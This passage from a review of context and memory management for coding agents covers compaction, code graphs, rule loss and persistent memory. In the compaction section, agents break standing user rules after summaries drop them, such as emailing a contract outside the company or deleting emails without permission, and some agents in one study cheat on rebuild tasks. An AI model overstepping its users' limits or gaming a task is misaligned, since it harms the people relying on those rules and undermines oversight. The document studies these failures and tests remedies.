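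An edit can have less visible effects elsewhere. *StateTape* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that rewrites a function, `load_config`, to read a different file format and raise a new kind of error. The agent's copy of the function is now out of date, and a helper for the old format is still in the history but no longer matters. Most importantly, `start_server`, which the agent has never read, calls `load_config` and must now handle the new error. Refreshing the files the agent has already opened would not reveal this.

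To measure how common such gaps are, Yu and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 on 48 tasks from SWE-EVO, a benchmark in which agents upgrade a project from one version to the next. They examined the agent's history at 403 points where it was about to make an edit. Of the tokens in that history, 73.4% were not needed for the rest of the task, and most of those were out of date. Of the tokens the agent did need, 58.5% were missing from the history.

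After 30 edits, the agent's context held an average of 28,600 tokens, about 3% of a million-token window, so it had plenty of room for the missing code. The same agent completed 58.3% of the SWE-EVO tasks, so missing code doesn't always lead to failure.

### Search tools, code graphs and indexes

An agent usually finds code by searching for a word, reading a file and following its references. If every file refers to three new ones, nine steps lead to almost 20,000 files, nearly all of Kubernetes. Sourcegraph argues that smarter models will face the same rapid growth in files to read, and that agents need search tools backed by an index of the code. Such tools can list every call to a given function without also returning comments and unrelated functions with similar names.

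Sourcegraph sells indexed search tools for coding agents. As evidence that they help, it cites 1,281 runs on its own benchmark of more than 40 large open-source repositories. In the most striking example, an agent with ordinary file tools spent 6,000 seconds tracing a resource-allocation mechanism through Kubernetes and produced nothing. With indexed search, the same model produced an analysis in 89 seconds that scored 0.90 out of 1. The tools raised the average score by 0.259 on codebases of 400,000 to two million lines but lowered it by 0.080 on smaller ones.

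Sourcegraph, the vendor, chose the tasks and the examples, and it gives no margins of error. The loss on smaller codebases is more believable because it goes against Sourcegraph's interests, and it may partly explain why simple shell search did so well in other tests. The claim about smarter models is weaker, because in the *ContextBench* results, changing the model raised the fix rate by up to 17 points with the same basic search commands. A better model still can't read 20,000 files, but it can make better guesses about which references to follow.

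A code graph records which functions call which others. Yu and colleagues' system, StateTape, updates such a graph after every edit and uses it to find which parts of the agent's history the edit has made wrong. A small, cheap model then refreshes or removes those parts and follows calls up to two steps away to fetch code the agent hasn't read. In the `load_config` example, `start_server` is one step away.

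Yu and colleagues tested StateTape with six models in Claude Code and Codex, on three benchmarks. It had the highest success rate in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain over the unmodified agents was 4.9 points on SWE-EVO, 2.7 on SlopCodeBench and 3.3 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. SWE-EVO has only 48 tasks, so a gain of 4.9 points is two or three tasks per model, and the consistency across models is better evidence than any single result.

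They also tested StateTape with parts removed one at a time, using Claude Sonnet 5. The full system gained an average of 4.9 points across the three benchmarks. Tracking whole files instead of functions and calls cut that gain by 3.4 points and reduced the share of missing code it recovered from 68% to 44%. This is stronger evidence for code graphs than the Prometheus result. One difference is that StateTape supplies related code automatically, while an agent with a search tool has to realise something is missing before it can look for it.

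Another remedy is an index that the model reads before it starts. AOCI, built by Liu and colleagues, gives each file a one-line entry with its role, importance, related files and main design decisions. Important files get up to 200 tokens and minor ones fewer than 50. On 19 tasks in five commercial systems, Liu and colleagues found no defects in the final code with AOCI, while three ordinary agent tools introduced defects in 12 of the tasks. This result, too, comes from the system's own developers.

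The index can also be too large for the context window. At 50 tokens a file, an index of Kubernetes would take 1.1 million tokens. A project that large would need an index of the index, or a search tool to select entries, and the agent would again have to choose what to read.

### Keeping the search out of the main agent's input

Searching produces a lot of text that is useless afterwards. A common solution is to give the search to a separate agent with its own context window, which returns only its findings. If that agent reads 100,000 tokens and replies with 500, the main agent's input grows by 500. Ehrlich and Blackman's agent Volt, described in the previous section, works this way, but they did not measure the effect of separate agents on its own. One risk is that a separate agent that made OpenHands' mistake might report only the MySQL code, leaving the main agent with no sign that SQLite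 and Oracle mattered.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) goes further and keeps the entire input outside the model. The harness stores it as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to examine it. For Kubernetes, the model could write a program that selects every file containing the word "allocate", sends each to a fresh model call with a question, and collects the answers. Fourteen million tokens is about 50 megabytes of text, which a laptop can search quickly.

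There is little evidence that this approach helps with code repair. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated it with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Letting the model call itself once improved accuracy on complex reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell when those calls could make further calls, or when the task was a simple lookup, and in one comparison the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) includes a test on code, but it consists of 50 multiple-choice questions about repositories and doesn't involve repairing code.

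Lossless Context Management, the method behind Volt, keeps the same idea but has the harness run the loop, so the model doesn't have to write a correct one each time. It also replaces any very large file with a reference and a short description, such as a list of its functions. On Oolong, the test of combining information from a long text, Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3, although Claude Code was slightly ahead on inputs of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Those averages leave out tasks where the model recognised the test data, and including those tasks shrinks the gap from 4.5 points to 2.3. Ehrlich and Blackman were testing their own product, and Oolong doesn't involve fixing code.

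### How much depends on the size of the window

In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), a new harness raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Once the input filled half the context window, the harness shortened older tool results to their beginnings and ends. It also detected when the model was repeating itself and told it to try something else, and it corrected or blocked a few troublesome commands. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes the experiment as changing only context management, but Lewis tested these changes only together, so the share of the gain due to context management is unknown.

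The window was also very small. Lewis gave Qwen3.6, an open model, 20,480 tokens, and the original harness ended the run as soon as they were full, even if the patch was unfinished. On the same 169 tasks, the advantage disappeared as the window grew:

| Context window (tokens) | Solved, original harness | Solved, changed harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

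Lewis ran each task once per setting, but the result is probably real, because three other open models also solved more tasks with the changed harness in the small context window. It mainly shows that an agent can't finish a task if the harness stops it halfway. A larger window solved that problem more completely than the changed harness did.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that managing the context helped most when the context window was small, largely because it kept runs from overflowing the window. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared harnesses on two recent models and found that the choice of harness changed token costs by a factor of up to 40 but success rates by at most 8 points.

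StateTape's gains are harder to explain this way, because Claude Code's history was far below a million tokens when Yu and colleagues measured it. Part of the gain may come from removing clutter. Hiding old tool results added an average of 2.0 points on SWE-bench Pro, more than half of StateTape's 3.3. On SWE-EVO, where one edit often makes others necessary, the same method added only 1.4 points, compared with StateTape's 4.9. Most of the benefit there seems to depend on precisely identifying outdated code and fetching code the agent had never opened, neither of which a larger window does by itself.

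## A standing rule lost when the session history was summarised

An agent can reread a file that has dropped out of its input, but an instruction the user typed may exist only in the conversation. For example, a developer might start a long session by telling the agent to leave the odd rounding in the invoice routine alone. If the harness later removes that message to free space, the agent cannot recover the instruction from the code.

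### How compaction works

Most coding harnesses free up room in the context window by compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90% to 95% of the window. The harness sends the model the session history and asks for a summary. In OpenCode, an open-source harness, the request covers finished work, next steps, the files involved, and any constraints that should persist. The harness then starts a new history with the system prompt (the standing instructions it sends with every call), the summary, and an instruction to continue.

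*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the summariser works without access to the user's later requests, so it has to predict what will matter. Each later summary builds on the one before, so a detail left out of one summary can't return in the next. Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor all carry the summary forward in this way. Because the model keeps nothing between calls, a rule missing from its input no longer affects what it does.

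A summary that cuts 100,000 tokens to 1,000 must lose some information, but it has room for a standing rule, which usually takes a few dozen tokens.

### One rule about outside email

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes an office assistant with a standing rule never to email anyone outside the company. The rule is in the session's history, not the system prompt. A user asks the assistant to forward a draft contract to an outside lawyer. It refuses and sends the draft to someone inside the company instead. It then reads files and calls tools for a few thousand tokens, until the harness summarises the history. The summary covers the state of the work but not the rule. When the user repeats the request, the assistant emails the contract to the lawyer.

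To measure how often this happens, Chen built a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each scenario starts with a rule, continues with a stretch of harmless work and ends with a request that would break the rule. Chen gave each model the same final request after either the full history or a compacted one. The request contained everything needed to carry it out, so a refusal couldn't be due to missing details. A program then checked the agent's tool call for violations, such as an outside email address.

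Five of the nine tasks involve company rules that a model could not guess, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emails in languages other than English. The other four involve actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database or disclosing a social security number. Chen ran seven models three times on each task under seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in total. Three conditions tested deliberate attacks. The other four had 189 episodes each, and three of them gave these violation rates:

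| Model | No rule given | Rule in view | After compaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model broke a rule that was in view, but after a single compaction, models broke it 30% of the time. Chen repeated the comparison on five of the models with twice as many runs and found a rise of 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43). For comparison, models given no rule at all took the forbidden action only 47% of the time (first column).

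DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than with no rule, and Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. The evidence is thin. DeepSeek had 16 violations in 27 runs after compaction and 10 in 27 with no rule, a gap that could be chance.

Nearly all the new violations were of company rules, where the rate rose from 0% to 50%. On the four tasks that models tend to refuse anyway, the rate rose to only 6%. A safety test that covers only well-known dangers would therefore miss most of the problem.

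Chen also had a language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Across all episodes, including the attack conditions, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. In a second check, on 81 episodes of ordinary compaction, they broke it in none of the 18 where it survived and in 40% of the 63 where it was missing. This is only a correlation, because the tasks whose rules vanish most easily could also be the ones where models are most likely to break them.

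### Three tests of the cause

In the most direct test, GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, but broke it 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted the rule. When Chen added the rule to that summary and changed nothing else, the violation rate returned to 0%. The missing rule therefore caused the violations, at least in this model.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five company rules and 15 runs per combination.

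| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came from its own summaries. When it acted on a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, it broke the rule about half the time. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure and the acting model does not, but the acting model also matters. In the top row, where DeepSeek wrote the summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. A cautious model may avoid an action even when no rule it can see forbids it.

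The wording of the summary request probably matters too. When Chen tried LangMem, a software library with its own summarising component, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs, although it had kept the rule reliably in ConstraintRot.

The last test put the same rule in different parts of the input. Compaction caused no increase in violations when the rule was in a system prompt that the harness preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in an instruction from the user, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in text returned by a tool. Whether the rule survived therefore depended on which parts of the input the harness summarised.

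### Shorter summaries, and putting the rule back

Summaries with tighter length limits lost the rule more often. As Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. For DeepSeek, violations rose from 20% to 65%.

A rule takes about 47 tokens, or roughly 35 words, so a 15-word summary can't quote it in full. The rule survived in 22% of the 81 ordinary episodes that Chen checked a second time, close to the rate for 15-word summaries. The headline figure of 30% therefore seems to reflect very harsh compaction.

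In Chen's fix, the harness stores the rules separately and reinserts them word for word after every compaction. This cut violations to 0% for all seven models and added 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. The agents still followed the rule when Chen stored it among 15 unrelated ones. The fix also did not make them overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

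Always keeping the oldest message also gave 0% violations, but only because the rule came first in every scenario. A rule that a user adds halfway through a session would not have this protection.

The experiment has limits besides the harsh compaction. With 27 runs per model and condition, even 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 11%. The histories ran to thousands of tokens, while a coding session can reach hundreds of thousands. Few of the tasks resemble programming.

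### Longer sessions and real users

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested the same failure at 100,000 tokens. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent violated it in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), which is close to Chen's result.

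The remedy worked less well here. When the user's first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One possible reason is that the summary can also distort the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional mail and spam, so restoring the rule would have left the agent with conflicting instructions.

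The harness must also recognise rules to put them back. A summariser condenses unlabelled safety rules as much as the surrounding text, according to *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026). Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message, copy any rules into a separate list and attach the list to the summary. The list captured over 90% of the rules, while the ordinary summaries they tested kept 17% on average. With the list attached, models chose the permitted action 93% to 96% of the time on two-option questions about what to do next.

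The coding evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues took 126 constraints from real bug reports and feature requests and found that no summariser kept more than 28.6% of them. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real Claude Code sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of 269 constraints. The two studies used different models to write the summaries, which may explain much of the gap.

In the real sessions, summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what to touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without the rule that the invoice routine is off limits. A ban on changing something also leaves no trace in the code, unlike a requirement for a new feature.

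Asking the summariser to keep constraints doesn't solve this. Salle and colleagues used OpenCode's standard summary request, which explicitly asks for constraints, on tasks where agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. Three rules forbade copying the original, using the internet and submitting work that wasn't the agent's own. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

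Averaged over the models, the first summary was missing 0.92 rules and the tenth was missing 1.93. Part of that increase may come from a change in the mix of models, because the GPT models lose more rules and compact more often, so they supply most of the later summaries. Chen did find a cumulative effect in a separate test, where violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction.

An agent that loses a rule doesn't necessarily break it. Some of the agents in Salle and colleagues' experiment cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why. The two models with million-token windows also got about the same benchmark scores whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The agents' work was on disk, where they could read it again. A team that judged its compaction by task scores alone would not notice the lost rules.

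### Prohibitions that fade without any summary

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that agents also stop obeying rules when their session history has not been summarised. Twelve models worked through a scripted investigation of a server fault. Early on, each read a policy file with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long report.

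Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time. Gamage attributes the decline to the policy file receiving less attention as the conversation grows, which would be a form of long-context degradation. Gamage argues that compliance with requirements, such as the incident number, doesn't decline because each reply that follows them adds another example to the history.

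The data don't fully support the general claim that prohibitions fade and requirements last. Mistral's compliance fell mostly on two prohibitions, those against bullet points and code blocks, and it obeyed the other three at least 87% of the time. Qwen 3.5 met one of the requirements, a closing tag on every reply, in fewer than half of its reports at every depth. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials, so not all language models show the fading. All eight rules concern formatting, and Gamage did not test whether a ban on revealing passwords would fade the same way.

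Length may not be the main cause. In one version, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools, which made violations more common in most models. Gamage also tested two of the models with neutral descriptions of similar length. Length accounted for 38% of the effect in one model and none in the other. Imitation could also explain the violations, because once a model uses bullet points, they stay in its history, where it can copy them.

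Chen and Gamage describe different failures, because the rule was gone from the input in ConstraintRot but still present in Gamage's conversations. Chen found that compaction made things worse even though it shortens the input, so length can't be the whole problem. But the uncompressed comparison was only 5,900 tokens long, so fading could still add to the damage in longer sessions. Repeating the rule near the end of the input could help with either failure, so an improvement doesn't identify the cause. To do that, someone has to check whether the rule was still in the input before it was repeated.

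Summarisers can also be more likely to drop a rule when the history is longer. When Wang and colleagues placed a rule at the start of an agent's history, summarisers kept it up to about 90% of the time at 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the best open model kept it 36% of the time, although the summaries were about as long as before. Summarising earlier might preserve more rules each time, but the history would have to be summarised more often.

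### What current harnesses keep

Some harnesses already restore certain rules after summarising the session. According to Anthropic's documentation, how Claude Code handles a rule depends on where the user wrote it.

| Where the rule is | After compaction in Claude Code |
| --- | --- |
| System prompt | Unchanged |
| Main project context file (CLAUDE.md) | The harness reloads it from disk |
| Context file in a subfolder, or a rule for certain files | Gone until the agent works with a matching file |
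| Conversation only | Survives only if the summary includes it |

The gap in the third row is usually harmless for a rule about editing a file, because opening the file reloads the rule. The last row matches Chen's experiment. Anthropic advises users to move such instructions into CLAUDE.md. Users can also tell the harness what to focus on when they start a compaction manually.

Codex preserves conversation better in at least one of its modes. *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, a developer's notes on the source code, describes a local form of compaction that keeps all the user's messages next to the summary. A rule the user typed would then survive word for word, though one the agent had read in a policy document might not. Rombaut found that Codex also restores its initial instructions after compaction. With models hosted by OpenAI, however, compaction runs on OpenAI's servers and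 returns encrypted data, according to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), so users can't check which rules survived.

Gemini CLI makes an extra model call to check whether its summary has lost anything critical. The smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues studied, mini-SWE-agent, never compacts its session history, so it loses no rules this way but has to stop when the context window is full.

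None of these methods forces the model to obey a rule it can see. To enforce a rule, Anthropic recommends a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before every tool call. A hook that rejects edits to the invoice routine works whatever the summary contains. Hooks can only enforce rules that a program can check, so a hook could protect a folder but not enforce a request to keep the design simple.

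## One project kept going for eight months, and tests of stored memory

Compaction removes part of a session. When the session ends, the next one starts with only what the agent or the harness saved. A project that lasts for months can go through hundreds of these restarts.

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes the development of a simulation engine with a large layer of Python for running and checking it. The project has 633,446 lines of code in 1,936 files, plus 448 files of design documents. At ten tokens a line, the code alone is about six times the size of a million-token context window. Since January 2026, Helwig has developed it almost entirely through Claude Code, setting the direction and approving the results while the agent does the work. Logging began in July and recorded 90 session boundaries in two months. At each one, the agent had to resume from a summary or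 from saved files.

Helwig describes four ways memory failed. After compaction, the agent often still had the plan but had lost the reasons for it. It also proposed work that earlier sessions had already done. Inserting more saved notes into the context to fix this created another problem, because most of the notes were irrelevant and readers learned to skim them. Finally, parts of the memory system could stop working without anyone noticing. An empty search result looks the same whether the index is broken or the project has nothing on the subject.

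### The subsystem that three sessions proposed to build

In three consecutive sessions early in the project, the agent proposed building a subsystem that the codebase already contained, finished but unused. Forgetting can't fully explain this, because the subsystem's design documents were in the agent's context each time.

Helwig responded with two changes. The project's standing rules now require the agent to check an inventory of existing subsystems before it proposes new infrastructure. The harness also inserts a DO-NOT-REBUILD warning when a request resembles something that already exists. The repeated proposals stopped, but Helwig made both changes together while the rest of the project was also changing, so he can't say which one worked.

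Both changes affected when the agent came across facts it already had, and what it had to do with them. When a design document sits in the background, nothing prompts the agent to compare the subsystem it describes with a new proposal. Requiring the agent to open an inventory before proposing anything forces that comparison. This suggests that the harness was at least partly at fault, although a stronger model might have made the connection unprompted, and nobody reran the three sessions with a different model to check.

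### How the memory system works

At first, Helwig relied on plain files, including an index and a log for each strand of work. The index has one line per memory, and the agent reads it first after every compaction. The agent adds entries to the logs without rewriting old ones. A searchable store followed in May, and automatic checks on it in July.

When a session starts, a script tidies the index and eleven checks test whether the memory system works. They print a single line that reports success or describes the fault and how to fix it. The harness then loads the project's fixed principles, Helwig's recent corrections and the latest decisions.

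During the session, the system runs a search only when a message shows an intention to build, investigate or decide something. It searches 19,065 passages from documents, logs, old transcripts and the project's git history, matching both keywords and meaning. It inserts a result only if enough rare words also appear in the message, so sharing a common word like "file" isn't enough. The inserted text contains a warning against rebuilding something, a warning that a claim may be out of date, or the history of an earlier decision.

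When the session ends, the system saves the transcript and extracts possible decisions and dead ends (approaches tried and abandoned). These go into a queue, where the agent usually confirms or rejects them, and Helwig reviews its choices in batches. Only 59 of 154 recorded decisions and 47 of 186 dead ends were kept. Helwig considers the high rejection rate a strength, because a store that kept everything would fill the context with noise again.

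The system inserted warnings far less often after Helwig added the filters. Before then, one type of warning appeared on roughly four out of five messages about building, investigating or deciding. During ten days in August, the system inserted text on three of 14 such messages and on none of the other 54. Helwig judged all three insertions relevant, but two were on automated messages that called for no decision, so only one warning reached somebody at a useful moment.

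The checks were useful too. The scripts that run the memory system failed 85 times in 78,933 runs, and all but one of the failures came in the first three weeks of logging. One fault was in a backup model that converts text into lists of numbers for searching by meaning. It produced lists of 768 numbers for an index that required 1,024, so it could never have worked, and each attempt to use it wasted about 18 seconds.

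None of this proves that the memory system prevented repeated work. Helwig studied one project and never ran it for a comparable period without the system. Claude's models also improved during the eight months. The evidence is self-reported, and Claude helped build the system, run it and draft the paper. Helwig did not measure how many tokens or how much attention the system required.

Helwig has published a plan for a better test. For 14 days the system will log its warnings without showing them, and Helwig and the agent will separately count how often a session starts rebuilding something that already exists. If the system logs at least five warnings and no session does this, the result will count against the system. At August's rate, 14 days would produce only about four warnings, although August was an unusually quiet month.

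### A decision that isn't in the code

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that tested memory on a fact agents could not work out from the code. A small repository contained two login modules that offered the same function, and the fact was which one the team had approved.

One session recorded the team's decision, and a new session then had to choose a module to import. Without the record, Claude Opus 4.8 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each chose the wrong module in all five trials, and their replies called the choice "a genuine tie". With the record, both chose correctly every time.

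Five trials can't show that the error rate is zero. An agent that erred 45% of the time would get through five trials without a mistake about once in 20 attempts. But a change from five errors to none, in both models, is very unlikely to be luck.

The 100% error rate without the record is less informative than it seems. Random guessing would have been right about half the time and would produce ten wrong answers in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, so both models probably tended to pick the module the team had not approved. If the team had approved that module instead, the models would have made few mistakes even without the record. Either way, they lacked the information needed to identify the right answer. That caused the errors, and using a stronger model made no difference.

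### Matched runs with and without memory

For most bug fixes, by contrast, the code and the bug report contain enough information to work out the answer. *VibeMemBench* (2026) measures how much memory helps with such tasks. It runs the same agent on each task with the same tools and budget, changes only the memory, and uses the project's tests to decide whether the agent succeeded.

The benchmark has 111 tasks from 90 repositories, along with 3,634 transcripts of an agent's earlier work in those repositories. For each task, the developers looked for earlier fixes that followed a similar pattern, and a model condensed each one into a short record of the bug type, cause, repair and lesson. The developers kept a task only if such a record raised the success rate of a reference model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

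They then gave these selected records to five other models and ran each task four times per condition. They also tested four existing memory systems on three of the models. Mem0 and SimpleMem extract short facts from transcripts, while MemoryOS and A-MEM keep pieces of the original text. Each system built its own store from the full history and supplied the record it ranked highest. The table gives the success rate without memory, then the change in percentage points.

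| Model | No memory | Selected record | Mem0 | SimpleMem | MemoryOS | A-MEM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 0.0 | −4.3 | −0.2 | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | +2.4 | −5.5 | −1.8 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 69.8% | +4.5 | −1.8 | −0.2 | −3.8 | −4.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | +3.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1% | +1.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

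The selected records raised the scores of four of the five models, and the average gain across all five was 2.3 points. Each model's 95% confidence interval includes zero, so none of the individual gains is statistically significant. The gains are also small given that the developers chose these tasks because a useful record existed. But all five models needed fewer steps with the records.

The memory systems did worse than no memory in 11 of 12 cases, with an average loss of 2.4 points. A control record of everyday sentences unrelated to software lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, so much of the loss may come from adding text that doesn't help.

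The developers examined 231 cases in which a model did worse with a memory system than without one. In 37 of them, the memory system had never stored the useful history. In 160, the model received relevant history, but the record left out the repair or buried it in raw transcript. For one task in the web library aiohttp, A-MEM supplied a 334-line record about a different bug. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed the bug it was asked to fix in all four runs without memory, but failed in all four with that record.

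Some of the 231 cases are probably due to chance, because a task that a model has solved four times out of four can't improve on a second attempt but can easily get worse. But long records do appear to cause harm. Deleting lines from them at random recovered nearly as many successful runs as deleting the lines that looked like misleading instructions.

### Why old transcripts help some agents and not others

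*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a more positive effect. It tested Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent first worked through a repository's earlier tasks in date order while one of five memory systems recorded notes. It then attempted a new task from the same repository with those notes available.

On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without notes, having them raised its success rate from 35.3% to up to 42.6%. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, notes had little room to help and could do harm. When the history mixed related and unrelated tasks, the average success rate rose from 35.3% to 38.8% on the 133 hard tasks but fell from 94.0% to 93.5% on the 50 easier ones. If those 50 are typical of all the tasks the agent usually solves, the net gain over the full set is about one point, which is much closer to the *VibeMemBench*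 result than the headline figure is.

Chen and colleagues also gave the agent complete transcripts of its earlier work in place of notes. The agent needed about a third fewer steps, mainly because it searched and read less. It succeeded about as often as with the memory systems, but used 16 to 33 million input tokens per hard task, compared with about six million.

In *Agentics* (2026), theahura, who runs a company that sells tools for coding agents, similarly reports that giving agents search access to old transcripts brought "zero performance benefit" on software tasks. The report is more credible because the company had built a product around such transcripts, but theahura gives no task counts or success rates.

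The finding also depends on how thoroughly that company documents its code. Every change already has a detailed commit message, a description and up-to-date documentation, and agents must read these before they start. The decisions that matter are therefore already on record, and a transcript mostly adds false starts. In Muku's repository, by contrast, the one decision that mattered appeared nowhere in the code.

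The results are consistent if the value of a saved note depends on whether the agent could find the same information elsewhere. A note about something the agent could rediscover by reading code or running a test saves some steps but seldom determines whether the agent succeeds. It can determine success when the information exists only in people's heads or in an earlier conversation. Public benchmarks consist almost entirely of tasks that an agent can solve from the code and the bug report, so they probably understate the value of memory in a legacy codebase, where the reasons for many decisions were never written down.

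Notes can also save more effort than the benchmark averages suggest. *Stratum* (Sehgal and Panahandeh, 2026) tested agents on eight real bugs. Agents that inherited an earlier session's memory found the faulty file in 21 of 24 trials, compared with 6 of 24 for agents that could only search the repository, and their median token cost was 4.5 times lower. The trials measured only whether agents found the file, which is one part of fixing the bug.

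### What current agents save, and who checks it

Coding agents differ most in who may write to their memory. Barbaste and colleagues compared the designs in source code from July 2026.

| Agent | What it saves | Who writes it | Who reviews it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | Facts from recent sessions | A background process extracts them and a separate agent merges them | Nobody has to approve them |
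| Gemini CLI | Project notes, and lessons from old transcripts | The main agent edits the notes and a background agent proposes the lessons | The user approves the proposed lessons |
| Claude Code | A folder of notes for each project | The agent | No separate review |
| OpenHands | Lasting facts, in the project's AGENTS.md file | The agent | No separate review, but a code review may catch errors |
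| Hermes | Two short files of notes, and searchable transcripts | The agent writes the notes and the harness saves the transcripts | No separate review |
| Pi and mini-SWE-agent | Nothing beyond the session record | – | – |

Codex removes passwords and similar secrets before it saves anything, and it ranks memories by how often later sessions use them. Hermes limits its two files to 2,200 and 1,375 characters and loads them only at the start of a session, so a note written halfway through takes effect in the next session. Of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, only Gemini CLI holds extracted lessons in an inbox until the user approves them.

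When people review proposed memories, they reject most of them. Helwig's project kept 38% of its decisions and 25% of its dead ends. At theahura's company, agents propose additions to the shared instructions every week, and the staff accept fewer than 20%. theahura concludes that the rest would have made the agents worse. Some may only have been useless, but useless notes also take up space. theahura adds that in thousands of sessions, no agent removed an outdated memory unprompted.

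### Missing, out of date or ignored

A memory failure can have three causes, and each needs its own remedy. The fact the agent needs may be missing from its input, present but outdated, or present and correct without affecting what the agent does. The saved input of a failed run usually shows which of these happened.

In Muku's experiment, the agent clearly failed because it lacked a fact, and recording the decision removed the failure. Missing facts don't always cause failures, though. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a small agent running on Gemma 4 31B, whose harness compacted the history at about 14,000 tokens. In 16 trial tasks, the agent made 83 exact repeats of an earlier command, file read or question, 53 of them after a compaction. But reminding the agent of its latest finding after each compaction did not measurably change how many tasks it solved. A small agent can usually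 find the same thing again in a few more steps.

Out-of-date memory can be worse than none, because the agent may rely on it instead of checking what is currently true. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on service tasks, such as bookings and orders, that ran over several sessions. The models tended to assume that information about a customer from earlier sessions was still correct, and they left out calls that would have verified it, such as a check that the customer was still a member.

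Chen and colleagues saw something similar in *MemDev-Bench*. They traced 115 failed runs to remembered solutions, all on tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory. Most often, the agent applied an old repair to the wrong component, even after finding the right files. In other runs, it adopted a solution whose assumptions no longer held, or kept following one after the evidence contradicted it.

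Helwig's project has a rule for such conflicts. What the running code does takes precedence over the notes, and the agent must check any function name in an old document before building on it. The agent should use facts it has established during the current session without checking them again. Helwig did not measure how well the agent follows this rule. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more on storing and retrieving information than on repairing or deleting it.

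The subsystem that agents in three sessions proposed to build is an example of correct information having no effect. Dolezal (2026), in *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, found a more common example in 107 sessions of Claude Code and Codex on Vercel's AI SDK, an open-source toolkit. The toolkit's packages depend on one another's compiled files, so a developer has to build them before running the tests. Agents worked this out from scratch in 59 sessions, on 40 tasks, although the project's AGENTS.md file lists the build step and Codex loaded that file every time.

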